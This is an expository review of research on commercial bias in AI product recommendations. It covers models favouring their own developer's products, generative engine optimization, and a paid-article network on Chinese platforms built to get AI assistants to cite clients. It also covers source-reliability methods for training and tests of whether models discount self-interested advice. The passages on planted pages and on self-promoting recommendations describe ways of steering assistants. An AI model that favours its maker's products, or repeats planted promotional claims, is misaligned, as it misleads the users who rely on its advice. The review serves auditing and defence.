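The clearest sign that models favor their own developer's products came from recommendations of AI assistants. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their recommendations, while other developers' models named it in 15 percent. This may reflect how a model learns to describe itself more than a general bias toward its developer's products, since Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other developers' models did.

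### A known brand against nine invented ones

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested how much a familiar brand name helps a product. In each trial, a model chose one of ten skincare products. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from fictional brands that the models didn't recognise. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected if names had no influence.

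When products are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference for one name can decide every trial, so a perfect record shows that the preference is consistent but not necessarily strong. Chu and Hou measured the preference's strength by making a fictional rival better. When the rival had clearly better specifications in a two-product comparison, the models chose the real brand only 3 percent of the time (1.7 to 4.6 percent, depending on product type). When the rival's only advantage was a rating about a tenth of a star higher, the models chose the rival 64 percent of the time. They estimate by interpolation that with an advantage of 0.075 stars, the rival would have been chosen half the time.

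That estimate averages results from three models that differed widely. With the slightly higher rating, the rival won 92 percent of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent with Gemini, but only 22 percent with Claude. Even with larger rating gaps, Claude's figure levelled off at about 42 percent.

These results show that models favour familiar names, but not that they have absorbed marketing. The fictional brands had no history, whereas the model's training data contained information about the real one, such as its product range, endorsements and customers' opinions. Chu and Hou acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of this information and of how often the name appears. A careful shopper might also choose the known brand when the specifications are identical, because an unknown company might not honour a refund.

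Chu and Hou argue that the models were not simply avoiding unknown names. If they were, an unknown brand should have needed the same large advantage to beat any real brand. With a slightly higher rating, unknown batteries beat Duracell 67 percent of the time, while unknown charging cables beat Anker only 43 percent of the time. This rules out a strong, uniform penalty for unknown names. A weak penalty combined with extra regard for Anker would still fit the results.

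Marketing text had a much clearer effect when the model read it along with the question. In a second experiment, again with identical products, the researchers added an invented claim of clinical evidence to the fictional brand's description. The brand's success rate rose from about 4 percent to 73 percent. Overt sales pressure, such as a warning about limited stock, raised it only to between 10 and 13 percent. When all nine fictional brands in a list of ten made the clinical claim, it no longer set any of them apart, and the real brand won 94 percent of the time.

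### Which pages assistants cite

Promotional pages can affect an answer in this way only if the assistant searches the web and finds them. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 web search and asked for recommendations in all 42 categories, it answered from memory every time. Other systems search much more often, and an industry has grown up around generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that AI assistants cite them.

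In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations over 90 days from Perplexity and small OpenAI and Google models. Most answers were about home internet service in the United States, and the rest were about specialised business software. The researchers later sent the same questions to the OpenAI and Google models again to observe their searches. ChatGPT read about 26 pages per question and cited three. Every page it cited came from its own search results.

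Among pages on the same website, how often ChatGPT's search returned a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32 percent of the variation in citations. Page features, such as length and headings, explained 2.8 percent. Some of the 32 percent is inevitable, since ChatGPT can't cite a page it hasn't found. The result places the selection in the search step but doesn't explain why the search returns certain pages more often or ranks them higher.

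The study also shows how easily GEO advice can appear to work. Across websites, pages with a question-and-answer section received 18 percent more citations than pages without one. When Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website, those with the section received 3 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Popular websites use these sections more often and get more citations for other reasons, so the first comparison mixes the effect of the section with the effect of the website's popularity. Comparisons of sponsored and independent drug trials have the same weakness.

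*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) covers 102 brands and 149,912 citations from five AI systems between March and May 2026. Only 2.9 percent of the citations pointed to the brand's own website, while 75.2 percent pointed to the websites of other companies.

About 78 percent of the citations went to businesses, many of which had something to sell in the same category. For judging bias, this total matters more than the 2.9 percent for each brand. Each brand is only one company in its market, so its share can be small even when companies together receive most of the citations. If 27 companies shared the corporate citations equally, each would receive 2.9 percent of all citations. Some of the cited businesses may have had no stake in the particular question, so 78 percent is an upper limit on the share from interested companies.

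Chen and Koudas found a similar split in the software market, where 2.6 percent of citations went to the vendor they had written the questions for and 46.7 percent went to its competitors. For home internet, 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations were to internet providers' own websites, compared with only 17 percent of Gemini's. The influence of sellers' pages therefore depends heavily on the market and the assistant.

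Kumar analysed data from Ranqo, a company he co-founded that sells brands a service for tracking and improving their visibility. He discloses this and describes the brands as a convenience sample. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a press release in which the marketing software company Yext attributes 86 percent of AI citations to "brand-managed sources". That figure and Kumar's can't both describe the same category of page, and Ranqo and Yext both have an interest in how marketers see the problem.

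Assistants may still choose better sources than an ordinary search does. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the websites cited in Google's AI summaries had higher credibility ratings than those on the first page of results for the same search. However, many brand-owned websites, which matter most here, had no rating.

### Why a rival's ranking is an interested source

In Kumar's data, ranked lists of the "best" products accounted for 21 percent of all citations, more than any other format. A company that writes such a list gains by placing its own product first and competing products lower, or by leaving them out. When a model searches for information about one of those competing products, the list may look independent because that product's maker didn't write it. Excluding the maker's own website would therefore remove only part of the bias.

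Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covers 232,000 citations of ranked lists about software from December 2025 to February 2026. About 11 percent of all the citations, and about 4 percent of ChatGPT's, were to lists in which the publisher ranked its own product. Peec AI, which sells data on AI citations, chose software because self-promotion is common there, so other markets may have less of it. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, found that recently updated "best" lists, including those whose publishers put themselves first, were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources.

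Companies that rank each other's products have opposing interests, as the makers of olanzapine and risperidone did when they ran head-to-head trials. If each company ranks its own product first, a reader who sees both lists can discount both top rankings. A model can do this only if its search returns both lists. A product that several competitors rank second may deserve more trust, since each of them had a reason to leave it out. But they may also have copied one another, or chosen a weak product to make their own look better.

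Peec AI found no decline in the share of self-promotional lists in its three months of data. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, lilyraynyc believes that Google has made these lists less effective for most websites, but that established brands can still benefit from them. If so, self-promotion works best for brands that are already famous, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of fame and marketing.

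### A network of paid articles

Some companies pay others to supply favourable pages. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such operation across three Chinese platforms where users publish articles. The paid articles look like ordinary writing and don't name a sponsor, so the researchers began with two cases they could be sure of. They paid a vendor for two harmless articles about a fictitious company and noted which accounts published them.

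They then searched for other clients named in those accounts' articles, found more accounts promoting the same clients, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed any of three signs of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing copied headlines with another account, or writing about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

This search identified 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and estimated that these accounts had published 466,357 paid articles, almost all for ordinary goods and services. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers.

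The size of the network is uncertain. An annotator checked 72 accounts, and 60 of the 65 that the rule had accepted seemed to belong to the network, a precision of 92 percent. But accepting all 72 would have been right 90 percent of the time, because only seven were ordinary accounts, and the rule had accepted five of those seven. Only 11 percent of the supposed paid articles name an identified client in the headline, and the researchers classified the rest by format, wording and the account's history. But the search also missed accounts. The researchers estimate that it covered about two-thirds of those it could have reached on Bilibili.

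In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, for recommendations in nine categories that the network was promoting. Network accounts had written 4.5 percent of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including apparent copies on other websites raises the share to 7.2 percent. Including every page that names the client raises it to 20 percent, but some of those pages are genuine news and reviews. Counting only pages written by network accounts, the share was 18 percent for Wenxin and zero for ChatGPT. These figures do not apply to shopping questions in general, because the researchers chose categories that the network had targeted.

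A second set of questions covered 14 clients. The assistants named the client in 52 percent of 334 answers and a leading brand in the same category in 68 percent. These figures don't measure the effect of the articles, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without them. Brands of similar size that hadn't bought articles would have made a better comparison than market leaders. The number of articles about a client had no detectable relationship with how often assistants named it, either in this set or in a separate test of 40 clients.

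Assistants named the client in 59 percent of answers that cited a page mentioning it, compared with 15 percent of other answers. A popular brand would show the same pattern without buying any articles. The abstract's claim that the work "demonstrates the effectiveness" of paid placement is therefore too strong, and the paper later describes the results as associations.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) provides better evidence of causation, though from a single case. The researchers paid for one article and compared an assistant's answers before and after. Within an hour, the assistant cited the page and gave identifying details that had not appeared in any earlier answer. The case shows that a paid page can change an answer, but not how often this happens.

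The network's largest campaigns also show why a model shouldn't count each page as separate evidence. Tang and colleagues found 1,185 articles from 188 accounts that named one client, a bicycle brand, and many of them ranked it first in the same supposed hierarchy of makers. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named a different brand as the leader and attributed the client's top ranking to commercial promotion, so an assistant can sometimes recognise such a campaign.

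Ranked lists became less common among the network's articles after a national television programme exposed the practice in March 2026, while headlines phrased as buyers' questions became more common. A filter that identifies commercial text by its typical wording could therefore become outdated, but the coordination between accounts would still be visible.

### Separating marketing from quality and fame

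An audit of product recommendations would first need a reference for quality. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* uses benchmark results to judge how models rank AI products. It finds that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. Laboratory tests could serve as the reference for batteries or solar modules. Buyers of face cream or running shoes want different things, so there may be no single correct ranking, and an auditor could measure only how the recommendations change.

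Hiding brand names is one way to do that. Chen and Koudas gave models five product descriptions of equal length, with the names either visible or masked. Revealing the name Spectrum made ChatGPT 33 percentage points less likely to put its service in the top three, while revealing the name Google Fiber made a top-three place 12 points more likely. In another version, they told the models that the names had been assigned at random. ChatGPT still put the same description in its top three 80 percent of the time under one name and 39 percent under another. A name effect isn't always an error, since the model may be drawing on accurate information that the description leaves out. Spectrum, for example, is a cable company, and many of the questions were about fibre.

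An auditor could combine this method with a change in the pages that the model reads. Suppose independent tests rate five products as equally good, and a model recommends one of them at these rates:

| | Independent pages only | Marketing pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Name hidden | 20% | 32% |
| Name shown | 30% | 45% |

Here the marketing pages add 12 points when the name is hidden and 15 when it is visible. The auditor would have to include the same verified facts in both columns, because a company's page may contain useful information that other pages lack. The auditor should also randomize the order of the pages, because in Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT cited the same page in 60 percent of answers when it came first and 43 percent when it came last.

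Testing with search turned off would show what the model recommends from memory, but memory and retrieval aren't fully separate. When ChatGPT already associated a brand with the question, it added the brand to its search queries in 67 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent otherwise. In 46 percent of its mentions of brands that the user hadn't named, it cited no page that mentioned the brand. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) includes a separate path for such mentions in its model of how brands reach an answer. An audit that examined only the cited pages would miss these mentions.

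The 10 points that the name adds in the left-hand column could come from fame, accurate knowledge or years of advertising. Parikh's request to name a brand gives a simple measure of fame, so an auditor could compare brands that models name equally often but that advertise very different amounts. Even then, advertising may have made a brand famous. A training experiment like the one on Chinese scripted news could separate the effect of advertising from that of fame. One copy of a model would train on a company's marketing and another on independent reviews of the same products, with the brand's name appearing equally often in both. If the first copy recommended the brand more, the frequency of the name couldn't be the reason. None of these brand studies included such an experiment.

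## Labelling and weighting sources during training

When preparing training text, a developer who doesn't want a model to absorb the figures companies give about themselves can use an algorithm to estimate each source's reliability, label each document with its source, or filter out commercial pages. To undo a directional bias, a method has to learn the direction and size of a source's errors. A general level of trust in the source is easier to learn but doesn't provide either.

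### Reliability inferred from agreement

Computer scientists call the problem of combining conflicting claims without knowing in advance which sources are good "truth discovery". *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle behind most of the algorithms. A source gets a high weight if its claims are often true, and a claim counts as true if sources with high weights support it. Since neither the truth nor the weights are known, the algorithm starts with a guess at one, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between them until the estimates stop changing much.

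The survey illustrates this with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and one gives Hawaii, so a majority vote produces the wrong answer. Truth discovery can produce the right one because the source that gives Hawaii has the best record on the other politicians. The other two sources make eight errors between them, but Kenya is the only wrong answer they share. Their other errors contradict each other, which makes them detectable.

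Many of the algorithms assume that sources work independently, so that true claims tend to match and false ones tend to differ. Vendors with the same interest break that assumption because their errors match too. Suppose the true value is 100, an independent tester reports 100 and three vendors report 110. An algorithm that starts with equal weights takes the mean, 107.5. Each vendor is 2.5 away from the mean and the tester is 7.5 away. If the algorithm now weights each report by the inverse square of its distance, each vendor gets nine times the tester's weight:

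(3 × 9 × 110 + 1 × 100) / (3 × 9 + 1) ≈ 109.6

The tester's share of the weight has fallen from 25 percent to under 4 percent. After another round it is about 0.05 percent, and the estimate is 109.995. The tester, the one honest source, has lost almost all its influence because it disagreed with the three biased ones.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms that start with equal weights may depend on the majority being right. They cite a task in which 62 percent of the correct answers came from only one or two of the 18 competing systems.

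Some algorithms look for sources that repeat each other's mistakes and reduce their combined influence. This would only partly help here. If an algorithm treated the three vendors as one source, the two reports would be 110 and 100, equally far from their mean, so the weights would stay equal and the estimate would be 105.

A more basic limit of weighting is that a weighted average with no negative weights always lies between the lowest and highest reports. If the tester's report is missing, no such weighting can bring the estimate below 110. The survey mentions a proposal to give very bad sources negative weights, since their claims are probably wrong. That can work for yes-or-no claims, but knowing that 110 is wrong isn't enough to determine whether the true value is 100 or 120.

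### What a reference measurement changes

At least one truth-discovery model does estimate the direction of each source's bias. *Parallel and Streaming Truth Discovery in Large-Scale Quantitative Crowdsourcing*, by Ouyang, Kaplan and colleagues, models people's estimates of quantities, such as the number of objects in an image. Like Jackman's model of polls, it treats each person's error as a lean, which can be positive or negative, plus random noise.

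But the estimates alone can't distinguish the true values from a shared bias, so Ouyang and colleagues assume that the true value is probably near the median estimate. That is reasonable when people err in different directions, but in the vendor example the median is 110. If the same pattern recurred across many products, the model would estimate a bias of zero for the vendors and −10 for the tester, and would then wrongly adjust the tester's figures upwards.

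A trusted reference measurement removes the ambiguity. If a laboratory establishes that the true value is 100, the vendors are off by 10 and the tester is correct, so the tester now receives more weight. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known truths can improve an algorithm's results.

Better weights still don't help with a new product that only vendors have measured. If they all report 130, an algorithm must have learned a signed bias of +10 from the earlier product to subtract it and estimate 120. The correction also depends on whether the bias is a fixed amount or a proportion. If vendors overstate by 10% rather than by 10 units, the true value is about 118. The earlier product fits both explanations, so the algorithm would need reference measurements for products with different true values to distinguish them.

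### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

A language model might learn during training which sources to believe, if the text shows where each statement came from. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) reported early evidence of this.

Researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people whose names had been replaced with random aliases. Separate training examples defined the aliases, such as by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two random six-character tags, so the model couldn't have known beforehand what either tag meant. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag linked xyz to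 Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but not on any questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well. Yet when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable tag. They call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage had changed how the model learned from later text.

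The size of the effect depended on how well a tag predicted whether a definition was correct. When each tag accompanied correct definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag accompanied correct definitions 95 percent of the time and the unreliable tag accompanied false ones 95 percent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones. If models treat real publishers the same way, a publisher whose pages are mostly accurate could more easily get a model to absorb a few skewed figures.

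The researchers used only artificial data and describe the differences in learning as "small but significant". The effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size, but disappeared for some word orders within the definitions. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

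Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a settled explanation for the main effect either. In the standard set-up, they couldn't tell from the model's internal activations which tag an alias's definition had carried, so they think it unlikely that the model checks the tag when it answers. That would be a problem for correcting figures, because a model can't subtract a source's usual error from a number if it hasn't retained which source the number came from.

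In this experiment, a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could make a wrong source seem reliable. If vendors' figures far outnumber a laboratory's in the training text, figures with the vendors' tag will agree with most of the text and look reliable. Ordinary training doesn't seem to have taught models much about reliability, since *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which finished models recognised reliable sources barely better than chance.

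The definitions were either right or wrong, so the experiment could show whether a model trusted a source, but not whether it had learned the direction of the source's bias. A numerical version could test both. Figures with one tag would always be a tenth higher than the answers given elsewhere, and the second stage would introduce new figures with that tag. A model that had learned only to distrust the tag would use the new figures less, while one that had learned the direction of the bias would give answers about a tenth lower than those figures.

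There is some reason to expect the second outcome. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the tag experiment as a case of a model inferring a source's reliability from its training data. It also cites evidence that models can infer a hidden value from clues scattered across many training examples. A constant 10 percent exaggeration is such a value, but none of these papers reports the numerical test.

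### Web addresses as source labels

Developers usually leave source information out of pretraining text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They used plain text for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without domain names. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 50 percent more text.

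Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so the model benefited from labels that showed only which documents shared a source. This is encouraging for detecting directional bias, because grouping a publisher's pages could help a model learn that the publisher's figures tend to be too high.

Gao and colleagues offered two explanations for the benefit but tested neither. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may organise the text better without learning anything about quality. If the second explanation is correct, a label might not change which of two conflicting figures the model gives.

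Adding a web address to a question also changed the answers. The model's score on a set of common-sense questions rose from 54.7 to 60.9 percent when the address of a trivia website came first, and fell to 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had apparently learned what text from each kind of site is like. It might therefore give a vendor's figure or a laboratory's, depending on whose address came with the question. This would keep the two figures separate, but someone would have to choose the address, and most users ask a question without one.

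Later studies found that the benefits depend on the type of label, how fine-grained it is and how the model is tested. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found that web addresses speed up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion word fragments performed as well as one trained without them on 100 billion. But the advantage appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples, and they couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' exact training schedule. Labels for topic and coarse scores for quality didn't speed up training. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that quality scores at least ten times finer worked about as well as addresses. However, those scores measure a page's educational value, so a page can score well even if its figures favour the publisher.

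Source labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained on labelled artificial text were worse at inferring hidden context from short prompts. A buyer's question about a solar module's power is short and rarely names a publisher, so it may not give the model enough information to infer the context.

These studies measured general benchmark scores and training speed. They show that models use source labels, but none of them tested whether labels reduce the signed error in answers about companies' products.

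### Trusting a source less and correcting its figures

Suppose a vendor reports 110 for a product whose true value is 100, and no one else has measured it. A reader who trusts the vendor less will move their estimate back towards what they would have guessed without the report, while one who knows that this vendor overstates by 10 can subtract 10 to get the true value.

| Guess without the report | Estimate with half trust | Estimate after subtracting 10 |
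|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 130 | 120 | 100 |

Half trust gives the right answer in the middle row only by luck. In the last row it moves the estimate further in the vendor's favour, because the reader had expected an even better product.

Distrusting a biased source also discards information. If a vendor always overstates its figures by exactly 10, anyone who knows this can subtract 10 and recover the true values. A careless but disinterested tester whose errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 has the same mean squared error, 100. An algorithm that scores sources by squared error would therefore weight the two equally, even though subtracting any nonzero constant from the tester's figures would make them worse on average.

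Correcting for a source's bias requires more knowledge than distrusting the source, and the correction can be inaccurate. For the older antidepressants, published effects were inflated by 32 percent overall, but by anywhere from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. Dividing every published effect by 1.32 would leave the estimate for the most inflated drug 28 percent too high and the estimate for the least inflated one 16 percent too low. Applying the same correction to every source would also penalise honest publishers and give them a reason to exaggerate. When the size of the bias varies this much, a model should lower its estimate and widen its range of uncertainty.

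### A five-level scale for commercial bias

Developers who can't measure each publisher's errors can still look for signs of commercial influence in the text. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, present a family of small language models that label documents for 18 properties, so that developers can choose what to train on. One property is commercial bias, which has five levels:

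| Level | What it means | Example from the labelling guide |
|---|---|---|
| None | No promotional language or commercial agenda | Academic papers |
| Minimal | Mentions products but stays objective | Balanced product reviews |
| Moderate | Mixes useful information with promotion | Informative company blogs |
| Heavy | Mainly promotional, with some information | Marketing articles disguised as information |
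| Pure marketing | Offers nothing beyond promotion | Sales pages |

To produce training labels, the team gave several leading AI models a guide of about 8,000 words and had them label a sample of documents, most of them from the web. People labelled only a small number of documents, which the commercial models had refused to process. The team then trained three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, to reproduce the labels. These models need little enough computing power to run on entire training collections, and the team has released labels for more than three billion documents.

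Idahl and colleagues checked their models against Gemini 3 Pro's labels for 3,000 documents. The largest scored 0.779 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. That score combines 17 properties, so it doesn't describe commercial bias alone. It also measures agreement with another AI model rather than with people or the truth. The researchers acknowledge that the models may share errors, which high agreement would hide.

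The propella-1 paper does not test whether training on the filtered text produces a better model, and describes this as the most important next step. It does show that a general quality filter lets marketing through. Nemotron-CC, a public training collection, sorts its documents into quality tiers, and even the "high" tier contains some that propella-1 rates as heavily commercial or pure marketing.

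### Sober pages with skewed figures

The guide's main indicators of commercial bias are a promotional tone, an intention to sell, a failure to mention alternatives or drawbacks, and an obvious sales pitch. A labeller can judge all of these from the text alone, without comparing any figure to a measurement. Applied as written, the guide would probably treat some of the sources in the earlier cases like this:

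| Page | Probable label | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Solar module data sheet | None or minimal | Power about 1.2 percent too high on average in 2024 |
| Journal article on a manufacturer's antidepressant trial | None | Published effects 32 percent too large overall |
| An autocracy's table of growth figures | None | Growth overstated by about 35 percent on average, by Martinez's estimate |
| Sales page that quotes a laboratory's result correctly | Pure marketing | None |

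A data sheet is plain tabular data, with no adjectives to reveal any bias. The guide uses academic papers as its example of text without commercial bias, but manufacturers publish their drug trials as academic papers. A filter that removed only the bottom two levels would keep the table's three skewed sources and discard its accurate one.

The scale also doesn't record which way a source leans. A vendor's product comparison can overrate its own product and underrate a rival's, but it gets a single label, so a developer can't work out d from the label, let alone β. The label is better suited to detecting spin.

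### What a model loses without vendor pages

Manufacturers are often the only source for a product's dimensions, ingredients or operating instructions. A strict filter would remove many of these facts along with the manufacturers' exaggerations. Filters for educational value already have a similar side effect. Idahl and colleagues note that the filter used to build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training collection, tends to remove text about business and travel.

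Removing one interested group can also bias the remaining text in the opposite direction. Suppose three vendors report 110, a laboratory reports the true value of 100, and two campaign groups that oppose the product report 90. The average of all six figures is 101.7. Without the vendors it is 93.3, which is further from the truth. The campaigners' pages would pass a filter for commercial content because the campaigners aren't selling anything. A news article that repeats a vendor's figure in neutral language would also pass, so the filter might not even remove the vendors' influence.

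A model trained without vendors' figures can't learn how they differ from independent ones. If a web search later brings up a vendor's page, the model will have little basis for correcting its figures. Keeping vendor pages in the training data and labelling them with the publisher's name would preserve the contrast. A specific name may also work better than a five-level quality score, since coarse quality labels did not speed up training, though faster training isn't the same as less bias.

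Developers could compare these options by training one copy of a model without vendor pages, one with unlabelled vendor pages, and one with vendor pages labelled with their publishers' names. They would then ask each copy about products whose independent laboratory measurements had been kept out of the training text. The average signed error against those measurements would show whether the labels had taught the model to correct vendors' figures.

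## Tests of whether models discount advice from interested parties

Labels and filters work before or during training. A model could also allow for a source's interest when it reads a claim, as a shopper does when a salesperson praises the most expensive washing machine. Psychologists call this motivational vigilance, which means adjusting how much to believe a speaker based on the speaker's intentions and incentives. It is separate from judging whether the speaker knows the subject. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models for this vigilance in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, measuring them against a mathematical model of a rational listener.

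### A rational listener and a salesperson on commission

The mathematical model comes from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. A speaker recommends an action that would bring a reward R_L to the listener and a reward R_S to the speaker. The speaker values the action at:

λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

The weight λ measures benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about their own reward. The speaker tends to recommend whatever has the higher value under this formula. The listener knows this, and judges whether the recommended action is good for them by comparing how likely the speaker would have been to recommend it if it were and if it were not.

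Suppose a buyer is choosing between washing machines A and B. One suits her (worth 1) and the other doesn't (worth 0), but she has no idea which is which. The salesperson earns a commission worth 1 to him on A and nothing on B. His λ is 0.5, so he gives her benefit and his commission equal weight. If A suits her, he values A at 1 and B at 0, so he almost always recommends A. If B suits her, he values both machines at 0.5 and recommends A half the time. He is therefore about twice as likely to recommend A when it is the right machine, and his recommendation of A should raise her confidence in it from 50 to about 67 percent.

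The table shows the same calculation for other values of λ. Here the salesperson is assumed to be slightly inconsistent, so the odds that he recommends A over B are e raised to five times the difference in value.

| Salesperson's λ | Confidence in A after he recommends it, no commission | With a commission on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 93% |

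The commission lowers a half-selfish salesperson's credibility by about 26 points and a kind one's by only 5. If the half-selfish salesperson recommends B despite the commission, the buyer should be about 99 percent confident in B.

At λ = 0 the buyer stays at 50 percent. She can only discount the advice, because a bare recommendation contains no figure for her to correct.

People behave much as the formula predicts. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports an experiment in which 626 Americans judged a recommended credit card, house or drug. The people recommending them varied in how close they were to the participant and how much they stood to gain. In each scenario, average ratings across the 16 combinations of closeness and gain correlated with the formula's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. A much simpler rule, subtracting incentive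 from benevolence, fitted about as well.

A second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by linking the rewards. It split the credit card's referral bonus, for example, between the adviser and the person who took the advice. Larger bonuses then made people trust the advice more, as the rational model predicts and the crude rule does not. So a good test of vigilance shouldn't reward a model for discounting advice from every speaker who gets paid. Wu and colleagues did not include linked rewards, so their results can't show whether language models distinguish shared rewards from those that go only to the adviser.

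### Advice or a stolen glance

Wu and colleagues began with a simpler distinction, between advice from someone who may want to mislead and an answer seen over their shoulder, which wasn't meant for anyone. They adapted a two-player game from *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* The players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more of one colour there are. Player 2 gets harder pictures with the same answers. After a first guess, Player 2 sees either a number Player 1 chose to send as advice or Player 1's actual answer, and may then revise the guess.

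GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both roles. As Player 2, both moved less towards advice than towards an answer they had "spied", and they moved less when the players were competing than when they shared the prize. People do the same, although they moved almost as far towards advice (34 percent of the way) as towards a spied answer (37 percent).

When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved further towards Player 1 in every condition, by more than 60 percent of the distance in three of the four cases. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning can inflate trust. Some of the movement may have been sensible, because a player who is often wrong should rely more on someone with an easier picture. The models' first guesses were right only 16 to 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people. The instructions also told the models that the advice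 did not have to be honest, a warning that web pages do not give.

### Sixteen recommendations

In the second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave ten models the credit card, house and drug scenarios. In the credit card scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a card and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Each model rated the card from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations. In separate conversations, it rated how much each person cares about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to them. The researchers put those ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the card ratings.

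| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
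| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The judgments of the four large models without extended reasoning all had correlations above 0.9 with people's judgments. The reasoning models did worse, especially when they were advising a user instead of deciding for themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it chose for itself, but −0.14 when it helped someone else choose. Noise may explain part of the reasoning models' worse results, because the researchers ran them 10 times per setting to save money and most of the others 40 times, but it can't easily explain a drop as large as DeepSeek-R1's.

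A high correlation shows that a model's ratings rise and fall with people's, but not that they change by as much. Suppose a $1,000 bonus cuts people's rating of the card from 80 to 40 and a model's from 80 to 76. If the ratings for smaller bonuses fall in proportion, the correlation is perfect, even though the model discounts the advice only a tenth as much as people do. The model also gave all 16 ratings in one conversation in which only the person and the payment changed, which made the purpose of the test fairly plain.

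*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a measure that does capture size. Its experiment places a model in a group conversation where several sources give conflicting estimates, and scores the model's own estimate as follows:

score = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (chosen source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model ignored the chosen source, and 1 means it adopted that source's figure. If a vendor gives 110, the others average 100 and the model answers 103, the score is 0.3. Some versions disclose a conflict of interest and others don't, so the difference between their scores is the discount that the disclosure produces. This difference comes closer to measuring how models handle β than any correlation does.

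### Three hundred sponsored videos

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the vignettes with 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube, in which a presenter praises a product for money. They used GPT-4o to remove the brand names so that models couldn't rely on prior associations with the products. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then rated the quality of each product, the value of the deal to the channel and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

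The correlation between the product ratings and the rational model's predictions fell sharply, to between −0.01 and 0.19 depending on the language model and prompt. The researchers then added a sentence asking the language model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. The correlation rose in all 12 settings, significantly in eight, but never exceeded 0.31. A reminder to look for spin had also helped models rate medical abstracts.

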